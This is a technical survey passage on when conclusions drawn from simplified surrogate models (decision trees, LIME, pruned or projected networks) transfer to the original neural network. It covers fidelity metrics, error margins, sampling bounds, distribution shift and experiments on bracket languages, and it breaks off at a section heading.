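# Faithfulness guarantees for simplified surrogate models of neural networks

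## What a surrogate model is and when a conclusion transfers

A surrogate model is a simpler model that people study in place of a neural network that is too large or complex to interpret directly. Suppose a bank's network gives every loan applicant a risk score between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. An auditor records the network's scores for a few thousand applications and fits a decision tree to them. The tree uses at most three yes-or-no questions, so it fits on a page. One branch predicts a score of 0.65 for applicants whose debt is above 40% of their income and who have been in their current job for less than two years. The auditor then concludes that the network scores applicants with high debt and a short time in their current job above 0.5.

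The auditor has read the tree and made a statement about the network. That statement may be true, or it may come from the particular applications in the sample or the tree's small size. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight leaves, so it has to group unlike applicants together. Two research traditions address the inference from a surrogate to the original system. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, researchers who replace a large system with a small one state a relation between the two that determines which proofs about the small system also hold for the large one. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, more often report a score for how well the surrogate agreed with the network on a sample of inputs.

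The auditor's procedure is ordinary practice. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying decision-tree explanations, gives a version of it in a few lines of code. The code trains a network, collects the labels the network predicts for the training inputs, and fits a tree of depth three to those labels instead of the true ones.

### Networks and the models that stand in for them

The original network is the one we want to draw a conclusion about. In the simplest case, it is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers z from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, applies a simple function φ to every entry, and passes the result, φ(Wz + b), to the next layer. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) uses the common choice φ(h) = max(0, h), which sets negative numbers to zero. The unit that computes one entry of the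 result is a neuron, and the number it passes on is its activation. The first layer takes the input, the last layer produces the score, and the activations in between are the network's internal steps.

Some surrogates can be built from the network's outputs alone. A global decision tree or rule list approximates the network over all the inputs of interest, while a local linear model approximates it around a single input. LIME, for example, generates variations on one input, runs the network on each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to those outputs. A distilled network is a smaller network trained on the larger one's outputs. For networks that read sequences, the surrogate can be an automaton, which is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them as each symbol arrives. However, people who extract automata often use the network's internal states too.

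Other surrogates are built from the network's own parts. A pruned network is the original with some weights or neurons removed. A merged network has one neuron where the original had several similar ones. Ashok and colleagues merge two neurons in a layer when their activations are nearly the same, removing one and giving its outgoing weights to the other. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers select because they think it produces a given behaviour. A replacement model is a copy of a language model in which sparse, more readable components replace some of the layers.

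### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Accuracy is agreement with the truth, which in the loan case means with who later repaid. Fidelity is measured agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the original's on some set of inputs. An auditor wants fidelity even where it lowers accuracy. If the network makes wrong predictions for people who have just changed jobs, a good surrogate makes the same wrong predictions. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) trains a tree on a classifier's predictions for the nodes of a graph, and treats every disagreement between tree and classifier as a deficiency of the rules, whatever the true label is.

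High fidelity does not guarantee accuracy. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted surrogates to regression networks on synthetic and real data and found that some matched their network closely but lost its predictive advantage over simpler models. In several cases, these surrogates did worse on the task than a linear model trained directly on the data. This can happen when the small part of the network's behaviour that a surrogate misses is the part that produced the advantage.

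A surrogate that is faithful to the network can still be wrong about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe how an explanation approximates a model, which in turn approximates a phenomenon. They argue that even if both approximations were perfect, nobody would have checked whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, measured something close to this. They had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict outcomes after stroke, using only the models' predictions. The surrogates it wrote reproduced the models' outputs on later patients with a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match. It also listed 601 unexpected relationships it found in the eight models without planted errors. Of these,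 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. Liu and Yang conclude that much of what a flexible model contains beyond the established risk factors is noise, which a faithful reading of the model reproduces.

A surrogate can match a model's outputs without matching its internal steps. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values for each layer closely match the model's activations on inputs from a stated distribution. A claim of faithfulness should therefore specify whether it concerns outputs or internal steps, and omitting this causes a good deal of confusion. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, and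 *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lets the choice of measure depend on the application.

Researchers have put far more work into comparing a surrogate's outputs with the original's than into comparing how the two models reach them. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that propose ways of evaluating explanations. For surrogate models, they found 34 that compare outputs with the original's and three that test whether both models reach those outputs for similar reasons. Those three compare which features matter to each model, or which changes to an input would flip its answer, without examining the models' internal computation.

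In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied a related case, in which an open language model stands in for a closed one but need not be simpler. They gave eleven models the same yes-or-no reading questions, deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, and recorded how far each deletion moved the model's confidence. Across pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the responses to deletions, which suggests that models can agree on an answer while relying on different sentences. The contrast is weaker than these figures imply, because some of the agreement on answers comes from both models answering correctly. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, agreement on outputs fell from 0.66 to 0.42 and 0.35 when they compared only questions with the same true answer. Deleting a sentence also tests only how models respond to inputs, so it can show that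 two models respond differently, but similar responses would not establish similar internal steps.

Examining a model's internals does not by itself establish how the model works, either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case where two research teams analysed the same algorithmic task and produced what looked like two valid mechanistic explanations of the same model, but the mechanisms contradict each other.

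### What a transfer claim has to state

To carry a conclusion from the surrogate to the original, one has to say how the two models are related, for which inputs that relation holds, and what property is being concluded. The auditor's sentence leaves out the first two. A full version might say that the tree's score is within 0.1 of the network's score for every applicant with an income between 10,000 and 200,000 a year, so the network scores every such applicant in this branch above 0.5. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is similarly explicit about a different kind of explanation, scores for how much each part of an input matters. It defines their faithfulness only relative to a given model, family of interventions and tolerance.

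The relation can be equality of outputs or closeness within some distance. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) describes a way of merging that produces a network equivalent to the original, and a looser way that allows more reduction and comes with a measure of how far the outputs deviate. The relation can also hold in only one direction. An over-approximation is a surrogate whose possible behaviours include all those of the original, so anything the surrogate can never do, the original can never do either. But the surrogate may produce a bad output that the original cannot. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) builds over-approximations by merging neurons and adding an error term large enough to cover the resulting change. Simulation and bisimulation, the central relations in the formal tradition, are stricter and require that one system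 can match the other step by step.

The domain is the set of inputs over which the claim holds. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe a range of surrogates, from those that need only agree with the original on a finite set of examples to those that satisfy g(x) = h(x) for all x in the domain. In between, one can require equality only on plausible inputs or only inside one region. Readers can easily assume a domain is wider than it is. Ashok and colleagues prove that if two neurons have equal activations on every input in a set X, merging them leaves the output unchanged on every input in X. The result does not apply to inputs outside X, even those very near it.

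Over a given domain, the relation can hold for every input, for all but a fraction δ of inputs, or on average over a sample. If f is the original model and g is the surrogate, the gap at input x is |f(x) − g(x)|. Suppose that on 1,000 applications the tree matches the network exactly 980 times and is off by 0.5 the other 20 times. The average gap is only 0.01, and the tree is within 0.1 of the network for all but 2% of the sample, but not for every application. The 20 exceptions may all be in the one branch that the auditor quoted. If that branch holds 5% of the applications, the tree is off by 0.5 on 40% of the branch.

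The mean gap limits how many inputs can have a large gap. If the mean is m, then the fraction of inputs with a gap above ε is at most m/ε, because a larger fraction would push the mean above m. A mean of 0.01 thus allows up to 10% of inputs to have a gap over 0.1, but we can't tell from the mean which inputs those are. If the mean was computed over a sample, the limit applies only to that sample, and extending it to future inputs requires an argument that they will come from the same source.

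The property matters just as much, because one relation can support some conclusions and not others. Suppose the tree and the network agree exactly on every applicant in the domain, and the applicants with less than two years in the job are exactly those under 25. The tree splits on time in the job, but the network may be using age. The conclusion "applicants with high debts and a short time in the job score above 0.5" transfers to the network, but "the network relies on time in the job" does not.

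In Liu and Yang's audit, the runs that produced the close-fitting surrogates also produced lists of specific faults, such as a sudden step in risk at a certain age. Of the 1,089 reported faults that a program could check against the audited model, 60% failed the check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failures were real features of the model that were too small to meet the check's threshold, but in 15% of all the checkable reports, the program could not find the reported feature in the model. The language model based these reports on its own queries as well as on the surrogate, so 15% is not an error rate for surrogates. It does show that false statements about particular features can accompany a high overall fit, and that each statement needs its own check against the model.

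### The margin rule

One kind of conclusion transfers by simple arithmetic. Let the worst-case gap, the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| over the domain, be at most ε. Then for every x in the domain

g(x) − ε ≤ f(x) ≤ g(x) + ε.

If the surrogate's output exceeds a threshold t by more than ε, so that g(x) > t + ε, the left-hand inequality gives f(x) > t, meaning the original's output also exceeds t. Likewise, if g(x) < t − ε, then f(x) < t.

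For the loan network, t is 0.5. Suppose someone has shown that ε is 0.1 over all applicants in the domain. The branch with a score of 0.65 clears the threshold by 0.15, so the network's score for anyone in that branch lies between 0.55 and 0.75, and the auditor's statement holds for all of them, including applicants nobody has seen yet. In a branch with a score of 0.55, the network's scores lie between 0.45 and 0.65, so some, all or none of the applicants may fall below the threshold. Because the surrogate's score is within ε of the threshold, it doesn't settle whether the statement holds, and the auditor has to establish a smaller ε (anything under 0.05 would do) or examine the network itself. For a single applicant, the auditor can just run the network. The rule is useful for statements about whole regions of inputs, where nobody can check every input individually.

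When a network gives one score per class and picks the highest, the surrogate's top class must lead every other class by more than 2ε for the conclusion to transfer, because the network's score for that class may be ε lower and a rival's ε higher. Ashok and colleagues use this test, with a separate error bound for each output. For the same reason, a claim that the score rises between two inputs needs a rise of more than 2ε in the surrogate. If the error bound holds for all but a fraction δ of inputs, so does the conclusion, though the exceptions may cluster, as before. A tree fitted only to yes-or-no labels provides no margin to check, because its output does not show how close an input was to the decision boundary.

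Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, applied the rule to 27 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They replaced each network, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, with one that has two hidden layers of ten. For each pair, they computed an upper bound ε on the worst-case gap, widened the region of unsafe outputs by ε, and tested whether the small network stayed out of the widened region. It did in 18 cases, which proves those originals safe. The test was inconclusive for the other nine, and checks on the originals showed that six were safe and three unsafe.

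The sizes of the gaps, ε, explain most of these results. ε was at most 0.026 in the 18 successful cases, but ranged from 0.037 to 0.18 for the six safe networks that the method could not prove safe. For the three unsafe networks, ε was under 0.007, and the small network correctly failed the test. Proving one of them unsafe by the same arithmetic would require the small network's output to lie inside the unsafe region by more than ε, but Xiang and Shao used the method only to prove networks safe.

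## What a fidelity score supports

Most claims that a surrogate is faithful rely on a fidelity score, which is easy to compute because the network's outputs serve as the correct answers. But the score is an average, and people usually draw conclusions from a surrogate about one branch, one group or one applicant.

### The usual metrics

For classifiers, the usual score is label agreement:

F = (number of inputs on which f and g choose the same class) / (number of inputs).

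In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* used this definition for TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a network. TREPAN labels the training examples with the network's outputs, and where a branch has too few examples, it generates more and labels them the same way. At each step it expands the node n with the largest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the estimated agreement there. With at most 15 internal nodes, the trees agreed with their networks on 94.1% of held-out examples in a heart-disease dataset, 95.9% in congressional voting records, and 92.4% and 85.7% in two DNA datasets. On the second DNA dataset, the trees matched the true label more often (87.6%) than they matched the network.

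A useless surrogate can have high label agreement. If the bank's network refuses 3% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 97% of the time. Per-class fidelity reveals this failure. It takes the inputs the network assigns to each class and computes the share that the surrogate assigns to the same class. Here, the surrogate scores 100% on approvals and 0% on refusals.

For numerical outputs, the common scores are the root-mean-square error and R². Over n inputs,

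RMSE = √( Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / n ),

R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the network's mean output. RMSE is in the units of the output. R² compares the surrogate's squared error with that of a constant guess at f̄, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate no better than the constant, and negative for a worse one. An RMSE of 0.1 gives an R² of 0.89 if the network's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, but only 0.31 if the standard deviation is 0.12.

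R² limits how many inputs can have a large gap between the surrogate and the network, but calculating that limit also requires the standard deviation of the network's outputs. Together they give the RMSE, and the fraction of inputs with a gap above ε is at most (RMSE/ε)². For example, with a standard deviation of 0.3, an R² of 0.92 means an RMSE of 0.085, so the surrogate's scores could be off by more than 0.2 for up to 18% of applicants.

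Squared correlation (r²) supports weaker claims about fidelity because it ignores differences in scale. Chlenski and colleagues use it because they compare different language models, whose confidence values may not share a scale. A surrogate that always returns half the bank network's score has an r² of 1, but it refuses nobody because it never scores anyone above 0.5.

When the network outputs a probability for each class, researchers often report a divergence between the two lists of probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence at one input is

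KL = Σₖ fₖ ln(fₖ/gₖ),

where fₖ and gₖ are the probabilities that network and surrogate give to class k. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, the two models' probabilities for any class differ by at most √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.02 at an input therefore limits the gap there to 0.1, and the margin rule applies with ε = 0.1. A mean divergence of 0.02 over a sample only limits the mean gap. KL is infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to a class that the network considers possible, as a tree does when a leaf contains examples of one class only. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by averaging the KL divergences of f and g from the midpoint between them, and it never exceeds ln 2.

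### Local fidelity

A surrogate built to explain one decision only needs to match the network near that input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made this the aim of LIME. For an input x and its variations z, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

D measures distance from x, and variations far from x get little weight. The width σ sets how fast the weight falls off with distance, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, since a feature that matters near x may not matter elsewhere.

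A local fidelity score means little unless the neighbourhood is stated, because the score depends heavily on the neighbourhood's width. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, replaced LIME's linear model with a piecewise linear one and measured RMSE on 50,000 synthetic points around each input. For a neural network trained on a wine dataset with 13 features, LIME's error was 0.064 at a width of 0.1 and 0.499 at its default width, which is about 2.7 for 13 features. The new method's errors at those widths were 0.008 and 0.202. It was more accurate than LIME at each width, but its error at the default width was higher than LIME's at 0.1.

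Recent work mostly uses variants of these formulas. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) computes R² on the variations around each input and averages it over a dataset. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine several kinds of data, also reports R² as the fidelity measure for a LIME surrogate. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) extends the approach to models that write text or edit images, using weighted squared and absolute errors alongside R². A linear surrogate cannot produce text, so it predicts how far the model's output moves when the prompt changes. A high score for this surrogate supports conclusions about the size of the change but not its content.

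Reviews define fidelity differently. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) uses the term for how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses it for agreement with the mechanisms behind a prediction, which is a claim about internal steps that none of the formulas above can test. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the evaluation metrics they found into 41 groups, so a reader has to check which formula each paper uses before comparing their scores.

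Two surrogates can also have similar local fidelity but give different explanations. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) fitted local surrogates for 250 people in a census dataset and changed how the explainer sampled variations of each person's data. The feature weights changed, but the surrogates' accuracy in predicting the target model, a random forest, on held-out points did not change comparably. Choosing the surrogate with the better fidelity score therefore does not settle which feature mattered most for a given person.

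### From the average to a group

Suppose a group makes up a share p of the inputs, and the surrogate disagrees with the network on a fraction d of the group. These disagreements alone make up a fraction pd of all inputs. Total disagreement is 1 − F, so pd cannot exceed 1 − F, and agreement within the group is at least

1 − (1 − F)/p.

In a pool of 10,000 applicants, a group of 200 makes up a share p of 0.02. With 98% agreement, the surrogate is wrong about the network's decision for 200 applicants, and these could be all 200 members of the group. With 99.9% agreement, it is wrong about only ten applicants, so even if all ten are in the group, it is right about 190 of the 200 members, or 95%.

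| Overall agreement | Group is 50% of inputs | Group is 10% | Group is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | at least 96% | at least 80% | no guarantee |
| 99% | at least 98% | at least 90% | at least 50% |
| 99.9% | at least 99.8% | at least 99% | at least 95% |

These figures are the tightest bounds that F and p alone can give, because all of a surrogate's disagreements may fall in the group. The bound holds for any subset of inputs, including a class or a branch of a tree. For instance, TREPAN's 94.1% fidelity on the heart-disease data guarantees nothing about agreement in any group smaller than 5.9% of the patients. The same reasoning applied to squared errors shows that the RMSE within a group is at most the overall RMSE divided by √p. If the overall RMSE is 0.05, the RMSE in a group containing 2% of the inputs could be as high as 0.35.

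The cases where the surrogate and the network disagree may not be random. If most of them are people in one group whom the network refuses and the surrogate approves, the surrogate makes the network look fairer than it is, even if its fidelity score is high.

Burger measured a milder form of this concentration. He trained a small network on a synthetic problem with two features and picked 50 inputs close to its decision boundary. Around each, he fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 random variations and tested it on 4,500 others. The mean squared gap between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 of the input being explained. With the sampling he used, only about 4% of the test points fall that close, so they hardly affect the overall score. Burger also compared the surrogate with a constant guess, using the score

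1 − (squared error of the surrogate) / (squared error of the constant).

This averaged 0.742 over the neighbourhoods and 0.258 near the inputs. He chose inputs on the boundary, where a network's output tends to change quickly, so the contrast may be smaller elsewhere. But borderline decisions are often the ones people want explained.

### What a sample proves

So far F has been the agreement on a known list of inputs. An auditor who wants to cover future applicants has to infer the true disagreement rate, q, from a sample. If q were the true rate, n independent samples would all show agreement with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives

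q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the surrogate and the network agree on all 3,000 samples, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 0.1%. The 95% refers to the procedure, which gives a false bound in at most 5% of uses.

When the sample contains disagreements, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range for q. With k disagreements, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which k or fewer disagreements would have a 2.5% probability, and the lower end is the rate at which k or more would have that probability. The lower end is the 2.5% quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, or 0 when k is 0, and the upper end is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). For 20 disagreements in 1,000 applications, the interval runs from 1.2% to 3.1%. For none in 3,000, the upper end is 0.12% instead of 0.1%, because the interval allows for error on both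 sides.

A high score on a small test set is weak evidence of fidelity. Craven and Shavlik used ten-fold cross-validation on heart-disease data from 303 patients, so each of the ten trees was tested on about 30 patients. A tree that matched its network on all 30 could still disagree with it on up to 9.5% of patients, at 95% confidence. An auditor has only one tree, and the average over ten folds is better evidence about the algorithm than about any one tree.

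To bound disagreement within a group, an auditor needs enough samples from that group. In a random sample of 3,000 applicants, a group that makes up 2% of applicants has about 60 members. Even if the surrogate agrees with the network on all 60, the auditor can only conclude with 95% confidence that the two disagree on at most 4.9% of the group. Lowering that bound to 0.1% requires 3,000 members of the group, which means either sampling the group directly or collecting 150,000 applications. If the auditor checks 20 groups and wants all the bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each bound can have an error probability of only 0.25%, which doubles the number of samples needed per group.

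These calculations require that nobody used the test inputs to fit or choose the surrogate. If the auditor fits ten trees and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements on the test sample, that tree's interval is too optimistic. The auditor can fix this by recomputing the interval from a fresh sample.

Averages of numerical gaps are harder to bound. For gaps between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true mean at √(ln 20/(2n)) above the sample mean with 95% confidence, or 0.022 above it for 3,000 samples. If the outputs have no known limits, a few rare inputs with very large gaps could dominate the true mean without appearing in the sample. For the same reason, random sampling cannot establish a worst-case gap over a continuous domain, however large the sample. If the gap is under 0.1 on all 3,000 samples, the auditor can conclude only that it is under 0.1 for all but about 0.1%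 of future inputs, unless bounds computed from the network itself support a stronger guarantee.

### When the inputs change

All of this assumes that future applicants come from the same source as the sample. It can still help when they don't, provided the change is limited. Let P(x) be the probability of input x under the old distribution and Q(x) its probability under the new one, and suppose Q(x) ≤ cP(x) for every x. Adding this up over the inputs where surrogate and network disagree gives

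disagreement under Q ≤ c × disagreement under P.

Suppose an advertising campaign raises the share of applicants under 25 from 10% to 30%, while the mix of applicants within each age group stays the same. The new distribution gives young applicants three times their old weight and everyone else less than before, so c is 3, and a disagreement rate that was below 0.1% will be below 0.3%. The subgroup bound is the special case where the new distribution includes only a group with share p. Each member then has 1/p times their old weight, so c is 1/p.

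If the bank starts accepting applications from self-employed people, who could not apply before, no such c exists. The old sample contains no information about them, and the surrogate's output may differ from the network's on every one. Even when c exists, the auditor has to justify its value, and two samples aren't enough to do that because the value must hold for every possible input.

A shift in the population can also change which explanation method scores highest. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, split a census dataset into two populations with different shares of high earners. They measured how often people with the same explanation got the same prediction. Anchors, which explains a decision with a rule such as "no capital gains and at most nine years of education", scored highest in one population, at 0.934. SHAP,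 which assigns each feature a share of the model's output, scored highest in the other, at 0.885.

### Matching the network and predicting the data

Eshbaugh used the simplest kind of surrogate, a linear function, to examine what a high fidelity score leaves out. His linearity score, λ(f), is the R² between a network f and the linear function that best fits its outputs. For each of three datasets, he compared this linear function with the network, and for two of them he also reported a linear baseline fitted to the true values.

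On synthetic data of the form y = x sin(x) plus noise, the network predicted the data with an R² of 0.98, while the linear surrogate and the linear baseline both scored about −0.01. The fidelity score λ was also −0.01, correctly reflecting that no line can follow this function. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92, so the surrogate fitted the network closely. But it predicted the true costs with an R² of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for the linear baseline. The surrogate missed 8% of the variance in the network's outputs, and the network's advantage over the baseline was 9% of the variance in costs, so the missed part could have included that whole advantage.

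It is less clear why the surrogate did so much worse than the baseline. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits on the data used for scoring, the surrogate's extra squared error would equal the part of the network's own error that a linear model could have predicted. The extra error is 11% of the variance in costs and the network's entire error is 13%, so nearly all of the network's error would have to be linear in the features. That is unlikely, because the network was trained to reduce this error. Some of the difference probably comes from the test split or how the models were fitted. The comparison with the network does not depend on the cause of the difference.

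Eshbaugh's third dataset was California house prices. He trained on districts in the middle 80% of incomes and tested there and in both tails. Fidelity was 0.289 in the poorest tenth and about 0.65 in both the middle and the richest tenth. But the surrogate's prediction error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle and 0.086 lower in the richest tenth. Fidelity therefore does not indicate which model predicts prices better.

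Burger holds that a surrogate is supposed to predict the network, which is a different aim from explaining the data, and asks for separate tests of fidelity and real-world accuracy. This reasoning is sufficient for the bank's auditor, who needs to know which applicants the network refuses. It is weaker when someone uses the surrogate to find out why the network predicts so well. That question is also about the network, and the surrogate in the insurance example could not be used to answer it, despite a fidelity of 0.92.

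### How many samples a local check needs

Each explanation of a single decision is a small surrogate with its own region, and someone has to check many of them. How much work this takes depends on whether several inputs share an explanation.

Dasgupta and colleagues define an explanation system's consistency as how often two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction from the model. For a decision tree, the explanation is the path to a leaf, so consistency measures how uniform the network's labels are within leaves. If the network gives 90% of the inputs in each leaf the label the tree predicts, the tree's agreement with the network is 0.9 and its consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. In general, consistency falls short of 1 by between one and two times the tree's disagreement rate.

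An auditor can estimate consistency only if at least two sampled inputs share an explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a sample somewhat larger than the number of distinct explanations is enough to estimate consistency to a fixed accuracy. In a test on census data, they used trees as both model and explanation, so the true consistency was 1. A few samples gave an accurate estimate for a tree with 64 leaves, but a tree with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 samples for the estimate to reach 0.9. If every input gets its own explanation, no finite sample is enough. The researchers construct two explainers that, with probability 1, give identical explanations on any sample, although one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5.

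Local linear surrogates are close to that extreme, since each input gets its own g. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) assume that each explanation comes with the region in which it is meant to hold. Their auditor sees a random sample of inputs, with the model's decision and the explanation for each, but cannot query the model. The auditor has to estimate how many explanations disagree with the model on more than a chosen fraction of their region. They prove that if the smallest region contains a share p of the population, the number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/p. With fewer samples, every auditing method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. They also give a method that needs a number of samples growing as 1/p, so the dependence on p is close to exact.

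Only points inside an explanation's region provide information about its accuracy there. By the 3/n rule, showing that a single explanation disagrees with the model on less than 5% of its region takes about 60 points in that region. If a fraction p of sampled points fall in the region, this requires about 60/p points in total.

The region a local explanation covers can be extremely small when inputs have many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation over a ball either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the ball or covers at most a share 3^(1−d) of the data. With ten features, that share is about one in 20,000, so collecting 60 points in the region would take about 1.2 million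 samples. With 20 features, it is less than one in a billion. The example is artificial, and real data often vary in fewer directions than they have features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that Anchors, which looks for large regions, can give explanations that an auditor can check for tabular data with few features.

Small regions also make explanations harder to fit. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, consider methods that fit all their local surrogates to one shared set of m real inputs, giving more weight to the inputs near the decision being explained. They measure error by taking a real input and testing on it the surrogates fitted at nearby points. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they prove that

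error on new inputs ≤ error on the fitting inputs + ρ × R.

R measures how easily the class of simple models fits random noise, and it typically shrinks as 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they all coincide and √m if none overlap, in which case the product ρR stops shrinking and more data does not improve the bound. Wide neighbourhoods keep ρ small, but a simple model may not fit the network well across them.

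In experiments on standard regression datasets, Li and colleagues found widths at which ρ grew only as about m^0.2 without a sharp rise in error. The extra term then shrinks as m^−0.3, so halving it takes about ten times as much data, versus four times for a single global surrogate. The bound applies to the average over explanations, so an individual explanation may be much worse.

An auditor who can query the network can mostly avoid this problem by generating as many inputs inside a region as the check requires. But the generated inputs may not resemble real ones. When Burger added random noise to five features of the census data, about 73% of the generated records were physically impossible, with negative capital gains, for example, or working weeks of more than 168 hours. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. At best, the other 27% are distributed like real records,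 and even then the disagreement rate for real people could be 3.7 times the rate measured on the generated records. In fact no finite c exists here, because values such as capital gains are exactly zero for many people and random noise almost never produces an exact zero. Burger also tried resampling the 150 real records nearest to each input. This avoids impossible people, but the supply of real data again limits the check.

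## Experiments on fidelity under new inputs

People often want a surrogate so they can predict what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs. A fidelity score measured on familiar inputs limits how much the two models can disagree on new ones only if the new inputs could have appeared in the original sample. When they could not, experiments can test how much the models disagree. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained networks on artificial bracket languages, which let them control how the new inputs differed from the old.

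### Bracket languages and their test sets

A Dyck language contains every string whose brackets close in the right order, so "([])[]" belongs to it and "([)]" does not. The depth at any position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Dyck-(20, 10) has 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which may be far back, and choose the same type.

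Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers, a kind of network that processes sequences, on 200,000 sentences of Dyck-(20, 10), with three random seeds. They scored the networks on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners, using four test sets of 20,000 sentences each. The networks were perfect on the set that reused patterns of opening and closing from the training sentences but changed the bracket types. They were nearly perfect on two sets, one of short sentences and one of long, whose patterns never occurred in training. They were about 75% accurate on the last set, which had brackets nested up to 20 deep, deeper than any in training.

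### Three ways to simplify attention

In a transformer, each position collects information from earlier positions through attention. The position has a query vector q, every position j it can draw on has a key vector kⱼ, and the share of attention that goes to j is

exp(q·kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(q·kₗ).

In these networks, the first layer appears to compute the depth at each position, and the second uses depth to find the matching bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified only the second layer's attention.

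One method was projection. They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences and computed their singular vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each. The score q·k is a sum with one term per direction,

q·k = (v₁·q)(v₁·k) + (v₂·q)(v₂·k) + …

Projection keeps only the first few of the 32 terms in these networks. Clustering sorts the sampled keys and queries into groups and replaces each vector with the centre of its nearest group, so people can read the attention as a list of cases. One-hot attention gives all the attention to the highest-scoring position and, unlike projection and clustering, doesn't have to be fitted to a sample of inputs.

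Two metrics measure how closely each simplified model matches its original. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' attention patterns, which measures how well an internal step matches. The second, "same prediction", is the share of cases where both models choose the same bracket.

### Agreement on seen and unseen brackets

With only four of the 32 directions, the projected model matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of seen structures. Agreement was much lower on unseen structures, although the original handled those almost perfectly. The clustered model showed a similar gap. Anyone studying either surrogate would have underestimated how well the network generalises.

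However, the seen structures are an unusually easy test set. Six brackets allow only five patterns, while 28 allow more than two million, so a test sentence rarely repeats a training pattern unless it is short. The longest sentence in the seen set has 30 tokens, including the start and end markers, whereas training sentences could have up to 512. Friedman and colleagues also tested a fresh sample from the training distribution. Almost all of its structures were new, and the results nearly matched those for long unseen structures. An ordinary held-out sample would have revealed much of the gap. Length does not explain the whole gap, because agreement was also lower on unseen structures of at most 32 tokens.

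Unseen depth is a clearer case of distribution shift, since no training sentence went deeper than 10. A model projected onto eight directions failed on many brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. A model with one-hot attention matched the original closely on every test set except unseen depth, where it was slightly more accurate. At great depths, the original sometimes gave most attention to the right bracket but enough to others to make its prediction wrong. One-hot attention removed this interference and so corrected some of the original's mistakes. An auditor who relied on this simplified model would overestimate the original's accuracy on deeply nested sentences.

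### Predicting computer code

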